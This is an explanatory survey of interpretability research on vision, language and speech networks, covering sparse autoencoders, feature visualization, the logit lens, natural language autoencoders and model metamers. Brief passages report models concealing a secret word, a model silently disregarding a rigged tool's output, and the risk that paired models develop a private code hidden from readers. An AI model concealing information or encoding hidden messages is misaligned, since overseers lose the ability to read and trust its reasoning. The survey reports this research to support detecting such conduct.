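There seems to be no published sparse autoencoder for VGG, although *SALVE* (2025) describes one for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The closest work on VGG-16, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), uses an older method, non-negative matrix factorization. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method rewrites activations as a sum of learned directions, but it allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths. Colin and colleagues chose it because its results are more stable and because a sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative values, which can't occur after a rectifier.

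They selected 80 units from VGG-16 and 80 from ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and expressed the layer's activations on those photographs using only ten directions. They compared the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants took a version of Borowski and colleagues' test, in which they saw nine strongly activating photographs and nine contrasting ones, and chose between two new ones.

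| Network | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |

Directions were clearer than units in both networks, and people understood directions from later layers better than those from earlier ones. The directions also mattered at least as much to the networks' answers as the units did. The gain in clarity was smaller for VGG-16. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG-16 seems to use less superposition, which makes its single units a somewhat better guide to its features. On a scale from 0 (a direction spread evenly over all units) to 1 (a direction along a single unit), VGG-16 averaged 0.45 and ResNet-50 averaged 0.40.

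The networks differed only in the tests of directions. This may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues, who tested single units, found all their networks about equally interpretable. But people can do well on this kind of test without understanding the unit. If the first nine photographs show fish and the other nine show dogs, they can choose the new photograph of a fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. For the results in the table, the researchers reduced this problem by choosing contrasting photographs from similar classes, though they say this only partly worked.

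Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured the size of the problem. They repeated the earlier version of the test but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have scored 50 per cent but scored 60.0 for ResNet-50 and 53.6 for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Some of the success in the earlier experiments on single units must have come from this too.

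In their new test, participants saw a feature's synthetic picture, nine photographs and their heat maps, then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, so they could not succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86, and four newer general-purpose networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score, so a feature can seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it.

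The study shows that people can understand many sparse-autoencoder features, but not that these features are clearer than single units, which it did not include. Other work tests whether the features affect what a network does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to check by intervening in the network. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing features inside an image generator reliably steers its pictures.

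### Objections to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly. Those in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* accounted for 71 to 90 per cent of the variation, and the missing part could contain something important, since networks can react strongly to tiny changes. Allowing more active features reduces the error but gives people more to read. Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily bring clearer features. SigLIP had the best reconstruction but the second-lowest score for clicks. A more informative test would be to put the reconstructed activations back into the network and see whether its answers change.

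The list of features also changes if one trains the autoencoder again from a different random start. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* counts two directions as a match if they are less than 60 degrees apart, which is lenient, but only 50 to 84 per cent of features had a match in a second run, depending on the network. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the networks' scores by at most 3.3 points, so the comparison between networks holds up. It also means that features which vanish in the next run can be as easy to understand as those that remain, so a claim about one feature needs a check in several runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

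Features also split as the list grows, partly because of the loss. Suppose a terrier activates two directions at right angles, "dog" and "wiry coat", each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "terrier" direction halfway between them can represent the same activations with a strength of 1.41. This lowers the loss, so training favours it if the list has room. The "dog" item may then stop responding to terriers, which would mislead anyone who relies on its label.

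One reply is that "dog" and "terrier" are both reasonable descriptions, just as a map can show countries or towns. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to learn coarse and fine features together. This makes the lists of features more useful, but there is still no single correct list, because the researcher chooses how long it is.

The most basic objection is that some features may not be straight directions. One example is the angle of a curve, which *Structuring Sparsity* handles by grouping items into blocks. Other activations may form clusters. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), an automatic measure rated a sparse autoencoder's directions as more interpretable than units, and directions found by clustering the activations as more interpretable still. But assigning each activation to one cluster is like allowing only one active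 item, and a patch of a photograph can show both fur and an edge.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

Overlapping features may also explain why networks are easy to fool. Suppose the direction for "airliner" overlaps slightly with 100 others, so that each adds a tenth of its strength to the airliner reading. In an ordinary photograph, few of them are active and a negative bias removes the interference. But someone who alters the photograph to strengthen all 100 by 0.05 raises the airliner reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The alteration would look like noise because the 100 features have nothing to do with airliners.

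*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests this idea on tiny networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units. When the researchers made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to fool. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, the networks became harder to fool and stored fewer features. Networks that arranged their features in opposite pairs were harder to fool than this trend would suggest, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

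The researchers could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active items reproduced the more resistant versions more accurately, which suggests they had fewer overlapping features. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, an image altered in a single step activated 128, and an image altered in many small steps, which is a stronger attack, activated 351.

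These results show that resistance and superposition are related in ResNet-18, but not that superposition causes the weakness there. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a link with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues that networks use real but fragile patterns. Under this proposal, training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon those patterns, which leaves fewer features to store. In the paper's experiments, this training did make networks drop more features, and the dropped features overlapped more with others than the remaining features did. If this also happens in large networks, the two theories are compatible.

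It would also help explain why synthetic pictures were more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, since each unit in the resistant network would have fewer meanings. If VGG-16 really uses less superposition than ResNet-50, it should be somewhat harder to fool, other things being equal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* doesn't test that prediction, because its only full-sized network is ResNet-18.

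## Why the same methods are harder on text models

Language models also have units and overlapping features, and researchers have tried to inspect them with methods developed for image networks. Feature visualization was hard to apply to text because it changes the input a little at a time. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried it on BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. They explain that a program can gradually turn a green pixel red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

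### Tokens and the gaps between them

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a fixed list of 50,257 tokens. It looks up each token's *embedding* in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, and the model does all its later calculations with those numbers.

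With 50,257 choices for each place, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. VGG-16 has far more possible inputs than that, so the number alone isn't the obstacle. The difference is that a small change to an image gives another image, while a small change to an embedding usually gives a list of numbers that belongs to no token. Here is a made-up vocabulary of three tokens, with embeddings of only two numbers, x and y, and a unit that computes 2x + y:

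```
token     embedding     activation
tea        (1, 1)            3
milk       (5, 0)           10
cup        (0, 6)            6
```

Suppose a program starts from "tea". The gradient is (2, 1), so a step of half the gradient moves it to (2, 1.5), where the activation is 5.5. No token has that embedding, and the nearest is still "tea", so rounding to a real token brings the activation back to 3. The program could take more steps before rounding, but by then it may be far from every token.

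Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured how far embeddings end up from real words when gradient ascent can change them freely. They used Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions, and compared each resulting embedding with that of the nearest real word. The average similarity was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles.

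Even tokens with similar embeddings may activate a unit very differently. Bäuerle and Wexler found a unit in BERT that responded strongly to "for" but much less to the tokens with the most similar embeddings.

### Blending words

Poerner and colleagues' solution was to let the program blend words and then gradually force it to choose. The input at each position is a weighted average of all the embeddings, and the program adjusts a score for each word. It divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and the softmax turns the results into weights. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on a single word:

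```
word      score     weight at           weight at
                    temperature 1       temperature 0.2
horse       2          0.67                0.993
jeep        1          0.24                0.007
pizza       0          0.09                0.000
```

The full method, called Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise to the scores so that the program tries different words. On Imaginet, it found five-word sequences that activated the chosen units more than any five words in the captions did.

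| Unit | Best five words in the captions | Optimized five words |
|---|---|---|
| A unit that predicts visual features | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.4) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.5) |
| The output unit for "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.3) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.5) |
| The output unit for "race" | finish line at a horse (9.5) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.3) |

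The numbers in brackets are activations, and the misspellings come from the captions. The optimized words for "race" show that the unit responds to motorbikes as well as horses, which the best caption did not show. Poerner and colleagues also noticed that words such as "a" and "and" rarely appeared in the sequences for the half of Imaginet that predicts what a scene looks like. The half that predicts the next word sometimes put them in the right place, as in "under an" before "umbrella". This suggests that only the word-predicting half had learned some grammar.

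Blending often failed on BERT, a much more complex model. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated the unit most. The program could change the words, so it should have done at least as well as its starting sentence, but it often ended with a lower activation. The word that works best by itself can have a low weight in the blend. In one run, "hands" was the best word for the position, but its weight was very low. When the temperature fell, the program could choose only among the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the unit strongly.

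Inversion, the attempt to rebuild an input from a layer's activations, worked better. Bäuerle and Wexler recovered more of the original sentence from early layers than from later ones. Words such as "for" and "and" were among the first to disappear. "Sites" sometimes became "venues", and "duties" sometimes became "interests". Similarly, VGG-16's late layers preserved the parts of a fox but not their arrangement.

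### Searching by swapping tokens

A later method uses the gradient only to decide which tokens to try. In the example with "tea", the gradient (2, 1) predicts that swapping in "milk" will raise the activation by 2 × (5 − 1) + 1 × (0 − 1) = 7, and "cup" by 2 × (0 − 1) + 1 × (6 − 1) = 3. These predictions are exact because the made-up unit is linear. In a real model they are rough, so the program has to run the model on each candidate.

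Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, took this technique from research on attacks against language models and added a penalty for unnatural text:

```
score = activation - λ × average surprise
```

A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, based on the tokens before it. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average surprise. Ordinary passages of 12 tokens have an average surprise of about 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40.

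The program starts with random tokens and keeps eight sequences, each with a different λ. In every round it makes 32 variants of each sequence by replacing one token, and then keeps the best sequence for each λ. Three hundred rounds take about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. For one unit in the second layer of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, the results included these:

| Optimized sequence | Activation | Perplexity |
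|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 82 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 549 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 156,520 |

The most natural sequence reads like a fragment of a report, but readers can't tell from it what the unit detects. To find out which tokens mattered, Thompson and colleagues replaced each one and measured how far the activation fell. This unit depended mostly on the tokens near the end.

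This is why people usually learn less from an optimized sentence than from an optimized picture. A person can recognize a curve at a glance. In a sentence of 12 tokens, perhaps two raise the unit's activation and the other ten make the text sound natural, but a reader can't tell which are which. Readers may also assume that the unit responds to the meaning of a word such as "agencies" when it responds to the full stop after it.

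Some units are easier to interpret. One in layer 10 responded most strongly to phrases such as "so for example", and also to "i.e.", the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found odd combinations, such as "example f.ie.", that hardly ever appear in ordinary text. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different random starts, so a single run could have missed the pattern. Below an activation of 5, the unit responded to many other things. A unit in layer 3 was puzzling even at its highest activations, when it responded to words like "modules", numbered lists and "depending".

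*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) applies a similar search to features from sparse autoencoders. It first builds sequences from tokens the model gives a high probability, then improves them by swapping tokens. It achieved higher activations than the older swapping method for 70 per cent of 486 features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its scheme for sorting features comes from *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods.

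Three raters then judged the sequences for 60 features. Sequences with higher activations were generally easier to interpret, and the new method's were the clearest. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to the older method made no significant difference, so natural wording may matter less than Thompson and colleagues expected. However, the raters had already seen a description of each feature and passages that activated it, so they were judging whether a sequence fitted a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern. For example, Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that would activate both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, and got "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". This makes sense to someone who knows both features and remembers that Iron Man's real name is Tony Stark.

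### Passages that activate a unit

Researchers can avoid gibberish by collecting real passages that activate a unit strongly, just as they collect photographs for VGG, but these passages can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ones that most activated units in its last layer. Among Quora questions, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs; among Wikipedia sentences, to historical events introduced by a date; and in novels, to characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

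Anyone who had used only one collection would have given the unit a clear but wrong label. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without being told how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a single unit, but in only 14 per cent of random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

Random mixtures of units did as well as single units, at 82 per cent. In AlexNet, random mixtures matched far fewer concepts than single units. The tests differ, because Bolukbasi's annotators could name any pattern they noticed, while network dissection uses a fixed list of concepts. But the result shows that a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the unit stands for that pattern.

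Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar activations, and each collection of sentences covers only a small part of the range of possible activations. The ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and to share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost buildings in a town may all belong to a hospital, although "north" doesn't mean "hospital". Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since one annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another found only 23 patterns in 40 sets.

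Some directions did have a stable meaning. For about 2 per cent of the pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the unit's activation rose. That is far more pairs than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every label on several collections. Bau and colleagues had checked the label of VGG-16's airplane unit in this way, by testing the unit on photographs from ImageNet.

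### Reading activations through the output vocabulary

Language models are easier to inspect than VGG in one respect. Most of them are transformers, which keep one list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds a correction to that list. After the last layer, GPT-2 scores each token as a candidate for the next one by multiplying the list by that token's embedding, number by number, and adding up the products.

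The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this last calculation after the earlier layers too, as if the model had stopped there. This method is known as the *logit lens*, because a logit is a score before the softmax. Suppose that the text so far is "She poured milk into the", and that the embeddings are the ones in the earlier example:

```
                 list         tea    milk    cup    top guess
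after layer 12   (1, 0.5)     1.5    5       3      milk
after layer 24   (0.5, 1)     1.5    2.5     6      cup
```

In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early predictions were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of the right type, such as "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "model with 175", the middle layers predicted "million" and later layers predicted a comma, although the correct word was "billion". The model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates by the middle layers. But when a passage required the model to repeat "plasma", it became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

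VGG has no equivalent. Its layers produce maps of different sizes, and each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it, so the activations of conv3_3 can't go straight into the final layer.

The logit lens works only if all of a model's layers represent tokens in the same way, which they don't have to. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rearrange its numbers at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would then show nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method is unreliable on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families because the representation drifts from layer to layer. In one GPT-Neo model, the logit lens gave nothing readable before layer 21. The paper's *tuned lens*, which learns a separate conversion for each layer, gave sensible guesses for the earlier layers too.

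Both lenses show only candidates for the next token and leave out anything else the activations contain. They show that a guess changed from one layer to the next, but not what changed it. They also score single tokens, while many concepts take more than one token to name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) therefore scores whole phrases against an activation, then checks whether the ranking of the phrases changes when the activation is swapped for one from a different text.

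### Descriptions scored by prediction

A second model can also describe a text model's units in ordinary words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages with a unit's activation on every token, and it wrote a short explanation of the unit. They then gave it the explanation and some passages without the activations, and it predicted the activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

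For example, suppose that the explanation is "words for relatives":

```
token           My    aunt    sold    her    boat     score
predicted        0     10      0       0      0
unit A           0      9      0       3      0       0.94
unit B           0      9      0       3      9       0.59
```

The explanation of unit B scores lower because it leaves out boats, which the unit also responds to. A label that covers only one of a unit's meanings will therefore score lower, as long as the test passages include the others.

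OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 units. Most scored poorly, and just over 1,000 (about 0.3 per cent) scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and the method worked less well on larger models. OpenAI also warned that an explanation covers only what activates a unit, not how the model uses it. For example, a unit that responds to full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

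*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring explanations, those for the top 0.6 per cent of units. Units responded in 64 per cent of the cases where their explanations implied they would, and the explanations predicted only half of the actual responses. The researchers also changed the units' activations and found no evidence that the model used those units to represent the concepts in their descriptions. This is a worse result than Bau and colleagues got by removing VGG-16's ski-resort units. GPT-2 may represent the same concepts in combinations of units, in which case changing one unit at a time would have little effect.

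### Sparse features and traced answers

Single units were therefore a poor starting point, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which find features spread over many units. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) described these features automatically. Many are easier to put into words than anything in VGG, because features of text often concern the meanings of words, which the language already has names for. Gemma 2 2B has one feature for text about magnets and another for words like "bit" and "little".

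Some features raise the probability of a particular next word, which may never appear in the passages that activate them. Cardoso and colleagues themselves wrote the descriptions for their raters because some patterns were hard to infer from examples.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed *attribution graphs* to find out how features combine to produce an answer. The graph for an answer contains the active features and estimates of how much each contributed to the others and to the next token. Each graph covers a single prompt, whereas GoogLeNet's curve circuit is the same for every photograph. This is because transformers use *attention*, a step in which each position takes in information from earlier positions in proportions that depend on the text, so the weights alone don't determine how strongly two features are connected.

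In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. But the researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

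Anthropic is still working on sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still complex and take work to interpret.

### Translating activations into sentences

A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe activations in sentences. By the end of 2025, researchers had trained *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Training them requires examples with known answers. An oracle's answer can also draw on hints in the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question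 changed the scores of the oracles trained for that study by up to 10 per cent.

Their main method needs no questions or answers. A *natural language autoencoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the list of feature strengths. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

```
verbalizer:     activation   → description of up to about 500 tokens
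reconstructor:  description  → rebuilt activation
error         = sum of (activation - rebuilt activation)²
share explained = 1 - average error ÷ average error of always
                      guessing the mean activation
```

The researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, because without this step the verbalizer writes nonsense. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. The share explained is between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the summaries and rises to between 0.6 and 0.8 by the end.

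The descriptions are very easy to read, but nothing in the training requires them to be true. The two models could even develop a private code, for example one that used the order of the sentences to carry the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

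A bigger problem is that the verbalizer often makes obviously false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

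Such checks are possible only for claims about the text, which people can read. To test claims about what the model was going to do, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the rabbit, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations gave a direction, which they added to the model's own activation at that point. About half the time, the second line then ended with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

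That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, at least in this case.

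### Whether better reconstruction means better descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions contain information missing from a model's own answers. They prompted Qwen3-8B, an open model, to estimate when a book was written, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, its answers were more accurate when it was given descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the text. The information must have been in the activations in some form, though the verbalizer may have made inferences that Qwen3-8B did not make while processing the text.

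Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description of the model's activations could show why it got a question wrong. They gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it chose the marked answer, they removed the mark and asked again, to see whether the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to tell from the description alone whether the mark had misled the model. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements they tried made much difference to the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even an accurate description of an activation can't fully explain an answer.

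Training for longer can make the descriptions less useful. On some tests, such as dating a book or naming the technique behind a mathematical answer, performance rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstruction kept improving. A verbalizer can achieve a good reconstruction by repeating parts of the text, but people learn nothing new from that. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones made the descriptions more accurate when done briefly at the end of training, but made them vague when done throughout.

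The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a related objection. A description may be detailed enough to distinguish one activation from others without explaining what the model does with it. The experiments with edited descriptions partly answer this objection, because they show that some of the content affects the model's output. But they don't show the steps in between, which an attribution graph is meant to show.

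The method has also been useful for comparing models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the activations of the original models from those of versions that had learned to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. Detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training was harder. The method did better at this than one that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best methods available.

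A failed feature visualization often looks like noise, so the viewer can tell that something is wrong, but a false description can be as fluent as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means. In one case, they had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did.

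## Speech models: turning hidden units into sound

Speech is easier to optimize than text because a recording is a list of numbers, and a small change to any of them gives another recording. The gradient methods developed for image networks therefore also work on speech networks. The results are harder to interpret, because a sound made for a hidden unit may not resemble anything that people have a word for, and a picture of the sound is difficult to read.

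### Waveforms and spectrograms

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and the measurements form a *waveform*. Some speech networks, such as Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, take the waveform directly. Wav2vec 2.0 receives 16,000 measurements for each second of audio and turns every 320 of them into a list of 768 activations.

Other networks start from a *spectrogram*, a table of how strong the sound is at each pitch and moment. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. Its input has 80 rows for pitch and 3,000 columns for time, according to the LessWrong post *analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders*.

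To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the waveform into short, overlapping windows and compares each window with waves of different pitches. Here is the calculation for one pitch and windows of only four numbers:

```
             window        × cosine      × sine      strength
                          (1 0 -1 0)   (0 1 0 -1)
sound A    1  0 -1  0         2            0            2
sound B    0  1  0 -1         0            2            2
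```

The strength is the square root of the sum of the two squared results. A and B are the same tone, but B starts one measurement later. This shift is the tone's *phase*, and the spectrogram leaves it out. A program that turns a spectrogram back into sound must therefore estimate the phases, and poor estimates make a voice sound hollow or metallic.

A spectrogram looks like a grey photograph, and convolutional networks can process it like one, but most people can't read it. In a photograph, a near object hides whatever is behind it, whereas sounds add together, so a single point of a spectrogram may contain a voice, a fan and a passing car. Sounds can also cancel out, as when the waveform (1, 0, −1, 0) is added to its opposite, (−1, 0, 1, 0), and the result is silence.

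The two axes of a spectrogram also mean different things. A dog in a photograph is still a dog if it moves up or sideways. A pattern that moves sideways in a spectrogram is the same sound at another time, but one that moves up has a different pitch and may be a different vowel. A single vowel also appears as several separate stripes at different heights, because a voice produces many frequencies at once.

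### Listening to units

The simplest way to hear what a unit responds to is to play the recordings that activate it most. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues at the University of Maryland (2021), in *Feature Sonification*, did this for Jasper, a speech recognizer. Jasper is a convolutional network like VGG, but its filters slide only along time. For each unit, the researchers collected the 20 half-second clips with the highest activations and counted the words and phonemes in them. (Phonemes are the basic sounds that make up words, such as the "sh" in "ship". English has about 44.)

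Units in the shallow layers responded to simple sounds. One seemed to respond to "o", and most of the speakers in its clips were men. Ghiasi and colleagues counted a unit as dominated by one sex if more than 90 per cent of its clips came from speakers of that sex. If men and women were equally common in the collection, chance would produce about 1 such unit in 25,000, but they were common in the shallow layers. They became rarer in the deeper layers, where the clips contained longer words. The University of Maryland's project page, *Sonification* (2021), compares this shift from simple sounds to longer words to image networks, whose shallow units respond to edges and whose deep units respond to objects.

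A real half-second clip can contain several phonemes, and a listener can't tell which of them caused the response. Real photographs have the same weakness. An optimized sound might separate the phonemes. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) applied gradient ascent to a speech network's input and subtracted the result from the original input to isolate what had changed.

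*Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), a blog post, adapted feature visualization to wav2vec 2.0. The program does the following:

1. Start with a random mixture of waves, in which the higher pitches are weaker.
2. Convert the mixture into a waveform, shift it slightly in time and add a little noise.
3. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the chosen unit's activation at one moment.
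4. Adjust the waves to raise that activation, while discouraging activity in neighbouring units and encouraging silence at other times.

Adjusting waves instead of individual measurements gave better results, as it had for images. Units in the early transformer layers produced sounds faintly like speech, which the post's author thought might represent phonemes or parts of phonemes. Maximizing a unit over the whole clip gave chaotic, repetitive sounds, with a human quality that the author found eerie or comical. The author also included sounds for later layers but didn't interpret them. These are one person's impressions, and nobody tested whether the sounds help listeners predict a unit's response, as Borowski and colleagues did with pictures.

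A third approach converts a whole layer into speech. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, trained a second network to synthesize speech from a recognizer's activations. Background noise and differences between speakers gradually disappeared in the speech from deeper layers. Automatic measurements of speaker identity and noise supported what the researchers heard. But a network trained to produce speech may supply a clean, average voice wherever the activations contain too little information. Image generators cause the same problem in feature visualization.

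### Sounds and images with matching activations

Two physically different lights can look the same. A screen, for example, mixes red and green light to imitate pure yellow. Scientists call such pairs *metamers*. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. A *model metamer* is an artificial input that produces the same activations in some layer as a natural sound or image.

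Model metamers exist because layers discard information. If a layer keeps only the larger number of each pair, then (7, 2, 1, 5) and (3, 7, 5, 5) both become (7, 5). Every later layer then receives the same numbers, so the network must give the same answer for both.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognize model metamers. To make each metamer, they started from white noise and used gradient descent to make the network's activations match those for a natural sound or image. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a similar method to invert VGG-16, but Feather and colleagues deliberately left out any penalty that would make the results look or sound more natural. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than two random examples'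 activations match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

To recognize a word in any voice, a network has to ignore many differences between recordings. If people ignore those differences too, they should still be able to recognize the word in a metamer.

| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in the main experiment | AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S | A convolutional network with nine stages and a ResNet-50 |
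| Participants | 22 | 20 |
| Task | Choose one of 16 categories | Identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, out of 793 |
| Score for guessing | 6.3% | 0.13% |
| Metamers from early layers | Mostly recognizable and close to the original | Mostly recognizable and close to the original |
| Metamers from late layers | Scores near chance; many look like noise | Much lower scores; they sound like noise |

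The speech networks worked on a *cochleagram*, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear. Feather and colleagues made metamers for stages of VGG-19 from the first block to the class scores. As with the other image networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers made for late stages, although VGG-19 still labelled them correctly.

The scores for sounds and pictures aren't directly comparable, because choosing among 793 words is harder than choosing among 16 categories. But people failed with both, so the unfamiliarity of artificial sounds can't fully explain the failures.

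The result seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from VGG-16, where even those from the fully connected layers showed recognizable parts of a fox. Their smoothness penalty explains part of the difference. When Feather and colleagues added a similar penalty for AlexNet, people recognized more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural images. Some of what makes reconstructed pictures recognizable therefore comes from the method, not the network.

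Training a network on adversarial examples made its metamers easier to recognize, for both images and speech, but training it to rely less on texture did not. For speech, altering the cochleagram during adversarial training worked better than altering the waveform. Even so, many metamers from late layers remained unrecognizable.

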